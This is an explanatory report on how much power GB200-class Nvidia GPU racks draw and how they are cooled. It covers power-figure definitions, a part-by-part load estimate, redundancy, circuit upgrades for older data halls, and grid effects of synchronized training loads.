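# Power and cooling of GB200-class GPU racks, and which data centres can host them

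## The rack, the building around it and the question

The GB200 NVL72 is a computer for training and running large AI models. The American chip designer Nvidia announced it in March 2024 and sells it as one complete cabinet, or rack. The rack holds 72 GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI), weighs about 3,000 pounds and draws roughly 120 kilowatts (kW). Liquid has to carry away most of the heat. A close successor, the GB300 NVL72, keeps the same layout with newer GPUs, and the two form the GB200 class of racks.

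Many working data centres are older than these machines and were designed for air-cooled racks that draw less than a tenth as much power. How many of them can host a GB200-class rack affects who can train the largest AI models and where. That number is hard to establish with a survey, mostly because "can this data centre host it?" combines several questions.

### What a data centre supplies

Power is the rate at which energy is used. A rack that draws 120 kW uses 120 kilowatt-hours of energy in an hour and 2,880 in a day. The electricity bill depends on the energy used, but whether a building can host the rack depends on its power draw, because every cable, breaker, transformer and pump has a maximum load at any one moment. Almost all of the electricity that goes into a computer comes out as heat, so the building must supply 120 kW of electricity to the rack and also remove about 120 kW of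 heat.

The IT load is the power that the computers themselves use. The whole site draws more because of fans, pumps, chillers and conversion losses. The usual measure of that overhead is power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is total facility power divided by IT load. A site with 10 megawatts (MW) of IT load and a PUE of 1.3 draws 13 MW. In *Best Practices Guide for Energy-Efficient Data Center Design*, a guide for the US Department of Energy, Van Geet and Sickinger (2024) put the IT share at over half of a facility's energy where the cooling is highly efficient, which means a PUE below 2. A good PUE doesn't show that a building can take dense racks, since a very efficient hall may contain only 5 kW cabinets.

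The racks stand in rows in rooms called data halls. Rack density is the power, in kilowatts, that one rack draws or that the hall's designers planned for it. Utility power passes through switchgear and then an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a bank of batteries that, as the teaching site MEP Academy explains, keeps the computers running while backup generators start and settle. Power distribution units or a busway (a rail of conductors along the row) then carry it to each rack position. The component with the lowest rating on that path limits the power available at the position, even if the substation has megawatts to spare and only the last ten metres of conductor are too thin.

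Most of this equipment comes with spares. N is the number of units the load needs, N+1 adds one spare, and 2N adds a full duplicate set. If a hall needs four UPS units, N+1 is five and 2N is eight. TechTarget, a trade publisher, notes that many organisations settle for N+1 because it needs less hardware. In a 2N hall, half of the installed UPS capacity is reserved in case the other half fails, so the nameplate ratings on an equipment list add up to twice what the computers may use.

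The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, grades them in four tiers. Staff at a Tier III site can shut down any component for maintenance without interrupting the computers, and a Tier IV site also keeps equipment failures from affecting them (Uptime Institute, 2021). Nvidia's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* recommends Tier III or an equivalent standard for the company's GB200 systems. But the tiers grade continuity of service, not the power available to each rack, so a bank's Tier IV hall can still supply only a few kilowatts per rack.

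A conventional hall uses air to remove the heat. The racks stand in rows, with their fronts facing each other across a cold aisle and their backs facing each other across a hot aisle. Air handlers push cool air into the cold aisle, often through perforated tiles in a raised floor. Fans inside the servers pull the air through, and the warmed air leaves at the back and returns to the air handlers. Van Geet and Sickinger give 18 to 27 °C as the recommended intake temperature, and a rise of about 6 to more than 22 °C across a server, depending on its type and load. Many operators seal the aisles with panels or plastic curtains, because hot exhaust that leaks back to the intakes wastes the cooling.

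This works well for ordinary servers but scales badly. Removing twice the heat at the same temperature rise takes twice the airflow, through the same floor tiles and cabinet front. Fan power grows with the cube of fan speed, so in an example from Van Geet and Sickinger, fans that turn 30% faster use more than double the power. Cables under the floor also obstruct the air, and they tend to accumulate. The guide advises operators with high-density servers to consider cooling them directly with liquid.

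### What is in the cabinet

A GB200 NVL72 is a stack of shallow drawers, or trays, 18 of which do the computing. According to Nvidia's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD*, each compute tray contains two "superchips", and each superchip joins two Blackwell GPUs to one Grace CPU, the general-purpose processor that runs the operating system and supplies the GPUs with work. That makes 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. Nine more trays hold switches for NVLink, Nvidia's high-speed connection between GPUs. In the layout shown in a tutorial at Hot Chips (2025), a chip-design conference, the switch trays sit in the middle of the stack, with ten compute trays on one side and eight on the other. Power shelves fill much of the remaining space.

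The rack's wiring is unusual. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (Raffi, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026) describes it for the GB300 version, which has the same make-up. Each switch tray has two switch chips, eighteen in all, and each GPU has eighteen NVLink ports, one to every switch chip. Any GPU can therefore reach any other through a single switch chip, at up to 1.8 terabytes per second. Across 72 GPUs, that adds up to the 130 terabytes per second that Nvidia advertises for the whole rack.

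All of this runs over copper. *Nvidia's Optical Boogeyman* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) counts 5,184 cables, with a total length of about two miles. They run through four cartridges at the back of the cabinet, and the trays plug directly into these cartridges. Nvidia (2024) reports adding over 100 pounds of steel to the frame so that it could withstand 6,000 pounds of mating force from the connectors.

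Nvidia's technical documentation describes the rack's cooling as a hybrid, with liquid for the GPUs and CPUs and air for other components, so the hall has to supply cold air as well as liquid. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the rack "fully liquid cooled" on stage in 2025, but the documentation is the better guide for planning a building.

### Why so much in one place

Operators have built large clusters from eight-GPU servers spread over many racks at much lower density, so 72 GPUs do not inherently need to share a cabinet. GB200-class racks pack them together because of how large models run.

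A large model is too big for one GPU, so engineers split it across several. In tensor parallelism, GPUs share the arithmetic of each layer and must combine their partial results before the next layer can start, so any delay leaves expensive chips idle. A mixture-of-experts model adds another kind of traffic because it sends each fragment of text to a few specialised sub-networks, which may sit on different GPUs. Bernadskiy, Carson and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Frontier MoE Training with 3D Integrated Optics*, cite studies in which this traffic accounted for 47% of the time of a forward pass (one run of data through the model), even over a fast interconnect.

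It helps to connect GPUs in groups with very fast internal links, called scale-up domains, and to join these groups through a slower scale-out network. Bernadskiy and colleagues give more than 12.8 terabits per second for each GPU and delays of 100 to 250 nanoseconds inside a group, against 1.6 terabits per second and 2 to 10 microseconds outside it. Before the GB200 NVL72, the scale-up domain in Nvidia's standard servers was limited to eight GPUs, so work that needed constant exchange among more than eight had to use the slower network.

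Copper cabling confines the larger group of GPUs to one cabinet. The faster the signal, the shorter the distance a plain copper cable can carry it. Bernadskiy and colleagues put the reach at about one metre at 224 gigabits per second per lane, roughly the speed of these links, and expect tens of centimetres at double that speed. They all work for Lightmatter, which sells optical interconnects and benefits from doubts about copper, so their figure needs checking against other sources. *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter. Status and Perspectives* (2026), also a work on optics, is slightly less strict and has the links in the GB200 NVL72 "well below 2 m" for the same reason. Huang's view is stronger evidence because his company sells the copper-based machine, and he acknowledged in Nvidia's *Transcript* (2026) of his conference speech that year that cabling has limits in how far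 it can drive a signal. Whether the limit is one metre or nearly two, the GPUs have to sit close to the switches.

Optical links can be longer, but they use power that copper leaves for computing. In the speech that Patel and Nishball quote, Huang said that optics would have needed 20 kW for the NVLink connections, out of a rack budget of about 120 kW. A rough check supports his figure. Bernadskiy and colleagues estimate that conventional optics, at 20 picojoules per bit, would use 288 watts per GPU at this bandwidth, which comes to 20.7 kW for 72 GPUs.

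Rev's *GTC Keynote with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang*, a transcript of the 2025 speech, describes an earlier Nvidia system called Ranger, which linked 32 GPUs. Huang said it was the right idea but "way too large". Nvidia then moved the switches from the compute boards into separate trays and adopted liquid cooling, which let it fit all the compute nodes into one rack. Short cables require close packing, which concentrates more heat than air can remove from so small a space. Lockwood (2025), an outside observer of the same conference, concludes in *GTC 2025 recap* that connecting more GPUs with copper makes commercial sense because it produces more output from each kilowatt.

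The density is still a design choice, and there are alternatives. Nvidia has described a version with 36 GPUs in a rack, and another that spreads the 72 over two racks, with half as many superchips in each tray. Huawei connects 384 AI chips across many racks with pluggable optical modules, although this uses more power. Nvidia's plans, as Huang set them out in 2026, include both a new cabinet that links 144 GPUs over copper and an optical option that joins racks of 72 into a group of 576. A building that can't host today's rack might suit some later designs and be even less suitable for others.

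### Three questions in one

When someone asks whether a data centre "can host" these machines, they may be asking any of the following:

- Can this rack position, with its present wiring and cooling, feed the machine and remove its heat?
- Does the site have enough power in total for the number of racks someone wants to install?
- Could the owner convert the building so that it would pass, and at what cost and delay?

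Whether a data centre can run one GB200-class rack is a separate question from whether it has enough total power for many. A hall that supplies 1 MW to 200 racks of 5 kW each has enough power on paper for eight GB200-class racks at 120 kW, with 40 kW left over. But no single position in the hall could run even one of them, because the busway, breakers and airflow at each position are sized for a load of about 5 kW. A university that has fitted a few liquid-cooled positions for a small supercomputer can run the rack, but has nowhere near enough power for ten thousand GPUs.

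Nvidia plans in rows of eight racks and gives each row a thermal design power (the sustained load, and so the heat, that engineers plan for) of 1.2 MW. Its architecture extends to 128 racks with 9,216 GPUs and beyond. Those 128 racks make sixteen rows, which come to 19.2 MW before adding the power the building uses for cooling. Frontier-scale training, which runs a single job on tens or hundreds of thousands of the newest chips, needs several times that. Huang said in 2026 that companies building at this scale are all looking for "land, power and shell", none of which refers to the wiring of an individual rack position. He added that power limits these companies once they have built.

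Whether a hall can be converted to host these racks is a separate question, which depends on the cost, the time needed and what the owner is allowed to change. The owner can rebuild an empty hall with a strong grid connection, but if the same hall is full of paying tenants whose servers can't be shut down, it may be impossible to convert for years, even if the engineering is feasible. Figures on typical rack density describe halls as they are now, so they don't show which ones could be converted.

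People began to treat these questions as one almost as soon as Nvidia showed the machine. Williams, writing for TechRadar, reported a remark by the hardware site ServeTheHome that not all data centres would be able to handle 120 kW, as many support 60 kW per rack at most. That is a fairly modest claim about rack positions. The claim that matters for AI is stronger, namely that few existing data centres can host a GB200-class rack because it needs more power and cooling in one spot than their halls can provide. On this view, frontier-scale training therefore has to take place at a small number of new or heavily rebuilt sites.

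## How much power one rack draws

Nvidia and the companies that sell its GB200 rack give different power figures for nearly the same machine. Nvidia puts the full rack at 120 kW. HPE (Hewlett Packard Enterprise) puts it at 132 kW, and Supermicro, another server maker, lists an "operating power" of 125 to 135 kW. Buyers can choose different drives and network cards, which probably accounts for a few kilowatts. Much of the remaining gap seems to come from differences in what each company counts as the rack's power.

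### Kinds of power figure

At least five quantities go by that name:

- Thermal design power (TDP) is the sustained planning load. Lenovo gives the GB300 NVL72 a TDP of 135 kW.
- Peak power is the most that the rack may draw for a short time. For the same GB300 rack, Lenovo gives up to 155 kW, depending on the workload.
- Installed supply capacity is what the rack's own power supplies could deliver. Nvidia fits a GB200 rack with eight power shelves of up to 33 kW each, or 264 kW in all.
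- Provisioned power is what an operator reserves for the rack when planning a building. Meta reserved 49.2 kW for a rack with 36 GB200 GPUs, half the usual number.
- Measured draw is what a meter shows while the rack is working, and it changes with the job.

GPUs can draw close to their full TDP under heavy load. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) reports tests on Kestrel, a supercomputer at the US laboratory NLR. Its GPUs are H100s, the Nvidia generation before Blackwell, with a TDP of 700 W. Their mean peak draw was 696 W on a demanding linear-algebra benchmark, and an idle GPU drew 72.5 W. A building must therefore be able to handle the full TDP, even if its racks draw much less for many hours.

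Installed capacity is the most misleading of the five. The 264 kW in a GB200 rack includes spare power shelves. Supermicro fits the same eight shelves but lists their total as 132 kW, because it counts four as working and four as backup. HPE also gives 132 kW, but for the whole rack. *AI Load Dynamics* (2025), a paper on power electronics, gives the same figure as the load that the rack's power system can handle, so HPE's number may originally have been a supply limit rather than an estimate of use. But HPE divides it into 115 kW of liquid-cooled and 17 kW of air-cooled load, as an engineer would for a heat load. The safest reading is that 132 kW is a design value for the cooling and wiring, and that a working rack will often draw less.

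Nvidia's 120 kW is best read as a nominal TDP. *Workload-Static Optical Circuit Switching for Scalable LLM Inference Decode* (Thürmer, Scotto di Perto and colleagues, 2026) uses it that way in a power model built on maximum design figures, and uses 135 kW for the GB300 version. Two of the paper's authors work at Nvidia. Supermicro's range also looks like a sustained design load with some allowance for configuration, although "operating power" could suggest a measurement.

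*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest account of provisioned power. It describes how Meta planned a 150 MW site with about 83,000 GB200 GPUs. Meta splits each group of 72 GPUs over two racks of 36. For one such rack, the engineers multiplied the power of each part by how hard they expected it to work, which gave a total of 56.0 kW from the building's supply. They then reserved only 49.2 kW, because the parts rarely peak at the same moment. Without these two reductions, the total was 72.1 kW, almost half as much again as the power reserved.

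Meta also planned to run its GPUs below their maximum power, so its reservation isn't directly comparable with the server makers' figures. At the full 1,200 W per GPU, Ardestani and colleagues give a budget of 56.2 kW per rack, or about 112 kW for 72 GPUs. That is still less than Nvidia's 120 kW, even though Meta's design needs twice as many CPUs and NVLink switches for the same number of GPUs. Much of the difference comes from Meta's assumption that the parts won't all reach peak power at the same time.

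Meta's measurements support that bet, although the racks' own power supplies gave inaccurate readings. Engineers compared those readings with an oscilloscope and with sensors on the panels that feed several racks. The power supplies consistently reported too much power, possibly because their makers prefer to err on the side of safety. The 70th percentile of each minute's readings came closest to the panel sensors. By that measure, a rack running a benchmark language model drew its reserved power when the GPUs' power limit was set slightly higher than planned. So 72 GPUs in this design drew somewhere near 100 kW during real work. A standard GB200 NVL72 with its GPUs at full power would draw more.

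A single rack position in an ordinary hall supports far less than 120 kW, so it hardly matters there whether a rack draws 120 or 135 kW. At a large site with 128 racks, however, the 15 kW difference adds up to 1.9 MW, enough for another sixteen racks at 120 kW each.

### The load, part by part

Most of the power goes to the GPUs. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's full-spec Blackwell B200 AI GPU uses 1200W of power* lists 1,200 W for each of the two GPUs in a GB200 superchip and 300 W for the Grace CPU and its input and output, or 2,700 W in total. TweakTown is a trade outlet, but Ardestani and colleagues give the same 1.2 kW maximum per GPU, and Lenovo rates the Grace CPU in the GB300 at 300 W. At these ratings, the 72 GPUs in a full rack draw 86.4 kW and the 36 CPUs draw 10.8 kW. The total is 97.2 kW, about four fifths of Nvidia's 120 kW.

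The remainder is much less certain, and the NVLink switches are its largest unknown. Thürmer and colleagues found no public power figure for the GB200's switch trays and assumed 1.7 kW each, or 15.3 kW for nine. They checked this against an Ethernet switch chip with a published power of 800 W, which would use 900 W if scaled to the bandwidth of the two chips in an NVLink tray. To include the rest of the tray, they used the ratio from another complete switch, which draws 913 W in total with a chip of about 500 W. This gave 1.64 kW per tray. The check is reasonable but indirect, since it assumes that Nvidia's switches resemble another company's.

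Other estimates of the switches' power are lower. Meta's plan allows 580 W for each switch chip, or 10.4 kW for the eighteen in a standard rack. *InfiniteHBD* (2025), a paper on optical alternatives to these switches, uses 275 W per chip, or 5.0 kW per rack. The estimates differ partly in what they count, because a switch tray also contains a small control computer and power converters. Meta's figure deserves the most weight because Meta had to power the actual equipment, though it is also a planning value.

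The power of network cards is harder still to establish, because Meta treats it as confidential, but it can be estimated from Meta's published totals. The parts with disclosed values add up to 48.6 kW of the 52.8 kW on the direct-current side, which leaves about 4 kW for network cards, optics and a few other items. Meta's 36-GPU rack has 72 cards for traffic between racks and 36 for general traffic. According to Nvidia's documentation, a standard rack has the same numbers, with four ConnectX-7 cards and two BlueField-3 cards in each of its 18 compute trays. The 4 kW is therefore a fairly good estimate for a standard rack too, although BlueField-3 cards have their own processors and may use more power than Meta's simpler cards.

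The table puts these pieces together. It is a rough sum for a GB200 NVL72 with everything busy and the GPUs at full power.

| Part | Number | Power each | Total | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs with their memory | 72 | 1,200 W | 86.4 kW | Published maximum |
| Grace CPUs | 36 | 300 W | 10.8 kW | Published rating |
| NVLink switch chips | 18 | 580 W | 10.4 kW | Meta's planning value; other estimates give 5.0 to 15.3 kW |
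| Network cards, optics, other items | – | – | about 4.2 kW | Estimate by subtraction from Meta's totals |
| Drives and tray controllers | 72 and 18 | 15 W and 50 W | 2.0 kW | Meta's planning values |
| Fans | – | – | 0.3 kW | Meta's planning value, probably too low |
| Losses in the power shelves | – | 4% of input | 4.8 kW | Meta's planning value |
| Sum | | | about 119 kW | |

The sum is very close to Nvidia's 120 kW, but that is partly luck. It falls to 113 kW with the lowest estimate for the switches and rises to 124 kW with the highest. The estimate of 0.3 kW for the fans is also doubtful. Lenovo's GB300 compute tray has eight fans, or 144 per rack, which would leave about 2 W for each. Fans that can turn at more than 30,000 revolutions per minute must need far more than that at full speed. A few extra kilowatts for the fans, and some more for network cards, would take the sum well into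 Supermicro's range.

Despite these uncertainties, the rack's potential power draw is high. The processors alone could draw 97 kW, before counting the switches, cards, fans and losses. An operator who wants a much lower draw has to slow the GPUs down, as Meta did, or put fewer of them in the rack.

Splitting 72 GPUs across two racks cuts the power drawn by each rack by almost half but raises the total by about a tenth. *AI Load Dynamics* gives 73 kW for a rack with 36 GPUs, close to Meta's undiscounted 72.1 kW. Two such racks draw 146 kW, against 132 kW for a single rack of 72 on the same basis. *InfiniteHBD* counts 36 switch chips in the two-rack arrangement and 18 in the single rack, so the additional switches probably explain a good part of the extra 14 kW.

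### The same GPUs in ordinary servers

Nvidia's GPUs are also available in air-cooled servers with eight GPUs each. These servers have no fixed rack density because the operator decides how many to put in each rack.

Eight H100 GPUs at 700 W each draw 5.6 kW, not counting the rest of the server. Meta's plan budgeted 17.7 kW for a rack with 16 H100s, as many as two such servers hold. Lockwood gives a limit of 1,000 W for each B200 in the eight-GPU server, 200 W less than in the GB200 rack, so the GPUs in one server can draw up to 8 kW. He also describes the B100, a Blackwell variant limited to 700 W so that manufacturers could fit it into existing H100 designs without changing the power and cooling.

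The DGX B300 is a later air-cooled server that uses the same Blackwell Ultra generation of GPUs as the GB300 rack. M Computers' *Advancements in AI Factory with NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra* (2025) puts its power draw at about 14.5 kW. Nvidia's reference design has four servers in each rack, which Nvidia says draw about 56 kW in total, but customers can change the layout to suit the power available at each position. Nvidia also offers a version for older data centres that fits conventional racks and runs on alternating current. An operator with 15 kW available at each position could install a single server per rack.

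Nine of these servers contain 72 GPUs and draw about 130 kW, close to the 135 kW TDP of a GB300 NVL72, so the electricity bill and the load on the substation would be similar. An operator can spread the nine servers over nine cabinets, whereas the GB300 design puts the whole load in one rack. However, the servers lack the fast copper connection among all 72 GPUs. For jobs that don't need that connection, a hall that can't run a GB300 rack may still be able to run the same generation of GPU.

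### The racks around the compute racks

A large training job also needs switches to connect the compute racks, storage for the training data and servers to manage the system. These sit in separate racks, so dividing 120 kW by 72 GPUs underestimates the power per GPU that a site needs.

Nvidia plans 1.2 MW for a unit of eight GB200 racks, or about 2.1 kW for each of its 576 GPUs. The racks alone, at 120 kW each, draw about 1.7 kW per GPU. Together they account for 960 kW, which leaves 240 kW for everything else. At HPE's figure of 132 kW per rack, only 144 kW would be left, so part of the 1.2 MW may be extra allowance for the compute racks themselves.

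A design by Vertiv (2025), which makes power and cooling equipment for data centres, has eight compute racks at 130 kW each and eight networking and storage racks at 14 kW each. The total is 1,152 kW, or 2.0 kW per GPU. The networking and storage racks take up half the positions but draw only about a tenth of the power. Many air-cooled halls could take 14 kW racks, so a building that cannot host the compute racks may still suit the other eight.

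Meta's whole site works out lower, at about 1.8 kW for each of its 83,000 GPUs, because of Meta's tighter power reservations and reduced GPU power. That figure includes the network between racks, which takes 8 to 9% of the 150 MW, and an allowance for storage and ordinary servers. For rough estimates, 2 kW per GB200 GPU is a sensible middle value, before any building overhead. At that rate, 100 MW of IT load would support about 50,000 GPUs.

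### Vera Rubin and the 600 kW class

Nvidia says the successor to its GB200-class racks, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is "now in full production". Like them, it has 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, but it needs far more electricity.

Nvidia's documentation for MaxLPS, a system for sharing a site's power among racks, gives the Vera Rubin NVL72 a TDP of 227 kW per rack in Max-P, the setting for highest performance. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* sizes the cooling for the same 227 kW, and GIGABYTE's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* allows up to 240 kW. Earlier figures were outside estimates. Thürmer and colleagues used 220 kW and noted that no official rack power existed. The industry site Hashrate Index gives about 190 kW for Max-Q, an efficient setting, and 230 kW for Max-P. Spheron, a cloud company, traces both of these numbers to a single analyst, Ming-Chi Kuo, so their appearance in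 many articles doesn't count as independent confirmation. Spheron also said that Nvidia had published no figure.

The rack still holds 72 GPUs, so the rise must come mostly from parts that each draw more power. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* reports that the power rating of each Rubin GPU rose from 1.8 to 2.3 kW before launch, partly in response to competition from AMD. Over 72 GPUs, that adds 36 kW, which is about the gap between the two estimates of rack power. But Spheron removed the 2.3 kW figure from its page because it could find no primary source, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

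Power per GPU now depends heavily on which kind of figure the seller uses. At 227 kW per rack, each GPU accounts for 3.2 kW. Supermicro fits 1,152 GPUs into a 5 MW unit, or 4.3 kW each. Their sixteen racks would use 3.6 MW, and the other 1.4 MW presumably covers networking, storage, cooling and some margin. Nvidia advertises 40,000 GPUs in 100 MW, or 2.5 kW each. At full TDP, the compute racks alone for that many GPUs would need about 126 MW. The advertised figure is possible only because MaxLPS relies on the racks not all drawing their maximum at once, and moves unused power to where it can be used. Meta relied on the same assumption for its GB200 racks, and it is now built into the product. MaxLPS can raise the number of GPUs on a site, but a position that has to support a rack in the Max-P setting still needs 227 kW.

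Hashrate Index expects Nvidia's planned Kyber rack, the 144-GPU cabinet that Huang has described, in the second half of 2027 and puts its power draw at 600 kW. Introl's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin breaks the GPU mold with 600-kilowatt racks* also gives up to 600 kW. Both are secondary sources on an unreleased machine, so the figure could easily change. If it holds, one Kyber rack will draw as much power as five GB200 racks at 120 kW each, with two fifths as many GPUs. An operator who reserved 1.2 MW for a row of eight GB200 racks could instead power five Vera Rubin racks, or two Kyber racks with almost nothing left over for the network.

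## Getting the electricity to the rack

Electricity passes through a long chain of equipment between the grid and the chips in a GB200-class rack. An older building already has most of this equipment. It falls short mainly in the last few metres, where one rack position now needs as much power as 26 racks of 5 kW.

### From the utility to the chip

Vertiv's *AI Reference Design #020* describes the full power chain for 48 GB200 racks in six groups of eight. Utility power first passes through an automatic transfer switch, which changes over to a generator if the utility fails. A main switchboard that can carry 6,000 amperes (A) then divides the supply among large UPS units. After these, power distribution units feed 400 A busways, which run along the rows at 415 volts (V). At each compute rack, tap-off boxes draw 60 A circuits from the busways, and a heavy cable called a whip carries each circuit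 to the rack. Each group of eight compute racks has eight busways, and each rack has two tap-off boxes on every busway that serves it. Four busways probably run along each of the group's two rows, which would give every rack eight circuits, one for each of its eight power shelves.

A power shelf holds six power supplies of 5.5 kW each. Such a supply usually works in two stages, first converting alternating current (AC) to direct current (DC) at about 400 V and then stepping that down to about 50 V, according to *Emerging Vertical Power Delivery in AI Data Centers* (Zahner, Habibi and Ferdowsi, 2026). The shelves feed a bus bar, a thick copper conductor at the back of the rack that supplies all the trays. Converters in the trays lower the voltage to 12 V and then, beside the chip, to less than 1 V, at which a 1,200 W GPU can draw well over 1,000 A.

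The voltage stays high for as long as possible to limit the current, which causes the losses. Halving the voltage doubles the current needed to deliver the same power, and the heat in a conductor grows with the square of the current. For direct current, power is voltage × current. A three-phase AC supply has three live conductors, and its power is √3 × voltage × current × power factor. The power factor is the share of the current that does useful work, which is close to 1 in good power supplies.

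A rack that draws 132 kW at 415 V and a power factor of 1 needs 132,000 ÷ (1.732 × 415), or about 184 A. The same power takes 2,640 A on the 50 V bus bar. Because 14 times the current would produce about 200 times the heat in the same conductor, the conversion to 50 V has to happen in the rack or right beside it. The table gives the current at other voltages, and for the 600 kW expected of Nvidia's planned Kyber rack.

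| Supply | Current for 132 kW | Current for 600 kW |
|---|---|---|
| 208 V AC, three-phase | 366 A | 1,665 A |
| 415 V AC, three-phase | 184 A | 835 A |
| 480 V AC, three-phase | 159 A | 722 A |
| 50 V DC | 2,640 A | 12,000 A |
| 800 V DC | 165 A | 750 A |

### Eight shelves for one rack

Eight shelves of 33 kW can deliver 264 kW, twice what a 132 kW rack needs. Nvidia describes this spare capacity in three ways. Its user guide for the rack (Nvidia, 2025) calls it N+N, or two full sets. Its reference architecture for larger systems (Nvidia, 2025) gives the six supplies in each shelf "N redundancy", which means no spare. The Nvidia white paper *800 VDC Architecture* (Huntington and Tu) describes racks of this generation as "8 to make 6", with a limit of 145 kW.

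These descriptions are compatible if some refer to a single shelf and others to the whole rack. A shelf needs all six supplies to deliver its 33 kW, so it has no spare. The rack can lose four shelves and still have 132 kW. Nvidia's *Power Supply Replacement*, a service manual, supports this reading, since it allows a technician to swap any one supply while at least four shelves are fully healthy. "8 to make 6" allows for the loss of only two shelves, after which the remaining six can still deliver 198 kW.

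The N+N claim only just holds. With a load of 120 kW, four shelves have about 12 kW to spare, roughly the output of two supplies. At the 132 kW that HPE gives for the rack, they have almost no margin, and the exact amount depends on whether HPE's figure includes the shelves' own losses. A GB300 rack that peaks at 155 kW needs a fifth shelf either way. Lenovo Press also lists the GB300 rack with only six shelves, depending on how much redundancy the buyer wants, so the number of shelves is worth checking before planning the circuits.

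The building's redundancy determines how many shelves fail together. In a 2N hall with two independent feeds, each feed would normally supply four shelves, so losing a feed would cut the rack to 132 kW. Vertiv's design has four feeds, any three of which can carry the load. If each feed supplies two shelves in every rack, losing a feed leaves six shelves working, as "8 to make 6" requires.

This arrangement also needs less equipment. Vertiv's *AI Reference Design #027* applies it to sixteen GB300 racks at 142 kW each, plus their support racks, for a total of 2,512 kW. Four 1,000 kVA UPS units supply them (kilovolt-amperes equal kilowatts at a power factor of 1), and if one fails, the other three carry about 837 kW each. Full duplication would take at least 5,000 kVA of UPS capacity instead of 4,000. An older hall with two feeds can power GB300 racks, but the GPUs may have to slow down when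 a feed fails.

### The circuits in an older hall

A common circuit in North American data centres supplies three-phase power at 208 V and 30 A. Operators usually load such a circuit to 80% of its rating, or 24 A, so it delivers about 8.6 kW (1.732 × 208 V × 24 A). A 132 kW rack would need 16 of these circuits, or 32 if every circuit is duplicated.

Even 32 of them couldn't power a GB200 rack directly, because the voltage is too low. Flex specifies an input of 346 to 480 V between phases for its GB200 power shelf. For its GB300 shelf, Flex also lists 200 to 240 V, so the newer rack might run on 208 V. But a 60 A circuit at 208 V, loaded to 80%, carries only 17.3 kW. Eight of these circuits would supply 138 kW, less than the 142 kW that Vertiv allows for a GB300 rack, even with none kept spare for redundancy.

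At 415 V, the same 60 A circuit is almost exactly the right size for the shelf. Nvidia's *Electrical Specifications* for the H100 generation gives the circuit's usable capacity as 32.7 kW, after the 80% limit and a power factor of 0.95.

In a hall wired for about 5 kW per rack, the owner therefore has to replace the branch circuits or tap-off boxes and the cables to each rack, and usually the busway or floor panel that feeds them. Even a 400 A busway at 415 V carries only 230 kW at 80% load, which isn't enough for two GB200 racks. Vertiv appears to use four such busways for a row of four racks. If the hall runs on 208 V, the transformers that supply that voltage can't be used for GB200 racks either.

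A data centre can often keep its UPS, switchboard and generators if they have enough capacity for the planned number of racks. However, they may not tolerate the way those racks draw power.

### Why thousands of GPUs rise and fall together

Ordinary servers run many unrelated jobs, so their peaks and dips in power draw mostly cancel out. In large-scale training, thousands of GPUs work on one job. Each GPU computes on its own share of the data, then exchanges results with the others, and none can start the next step until the exchange finishes. Power draw therefore falls in every GPU at nearly the same time during the wait, and jumps back when computing resumes.

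The job pauses for longer when it saves a checkpoint, a copy of its state from which it can restart after a fault. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) also describes faster ripples, at 5 to 30 Hz, within the high-power phase. Inference, or running a finished model for users, may cause smaller swings because fewer servers work in step.

Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues (2026), in *EasyRider*, report that an H100's power can fall by 80% within milliseconds. They estimate that a job on 50,000 GPUs might draw 35 MW while computing and 7 MW while communicating. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) calculates a swing of 66.7 MW for 100,000 H100s from the difference between full and idle power. This is close to an upper limit, since it assumes that every GPU drops to idle at once. In Meta's cluster, Ardestani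 and colleagues found that the power peaks of different GPUs and racks were milliseconds apart, which reduces the sharpest spikes but barely affects a dip that lasts a second.

Circuit breakers tolerate these swings fairly well because they respond to an overload's duration as well as its size. In an example from Ardestani and colleagues, a row-level panel tolerates a 10% overload for 17 minutes but trips after 60 seconds at 40%. When a load rises and falls every few seconds, whether the breaker trips therefore depends mainly on the average load. Meta's control software averages the power at each device over seven seconds and starts to slow the GPUs when that average nears 97% of the limit. It slows all the GPUs supplied through that device slightly, because a few very slow ones would delay the entire job.

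Generators change their output much more slowly than GPUs change their power draw. Jensen and colleagues report that a fast gas turbine can change its output by 10 to 20 MW per minute. At that rate, one turbine would need about 1.4 to 2.8 minutes to follow the 28 MW swing in their example, which the GPUs complete almost instantly and reverse seconds later. A large grid spreads the change over many generators, but a site that makes its own electricity has far fewer, so its voltage and frequency can move further from their normal range.

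A repeating load adds another risk. Groups of generators in distant parts of a grid can swing against each other at a natural frequency, and a load that pulses at that frequency can amplify the motion. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* puts a training step at one to ten seconds, which gives a main frequency of 0.1 to 1 Hz, within the range of these oscillations. According to *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025), grid monitoring reports have linked AI data centres to oscillations near 1 Hz. Jensen and colleagues also cite a 2019 disturbance in which a 0.25 Hz oscillation spread across interconnected grids and damaged generators hundreds of miles away. That event predates AI clusters of this size, so it is evidence for the mechanism but doesn't show how often training will trigger it.

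### Smoothing the load

Capacitors can cover the shortest dips. Nvidia's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes power supplies with capacitors that fill about half the volume and store 65 joules per GPU. They charge when the GPUs draw little power and discharge when the GPUs draw a lot. If a GPU's power falls by 1,000 W, 65 joules of storage can cover the difference for 65 milliseconds. Jensen and colleagues independently put the limit of this approach at about 60 milliseconds.

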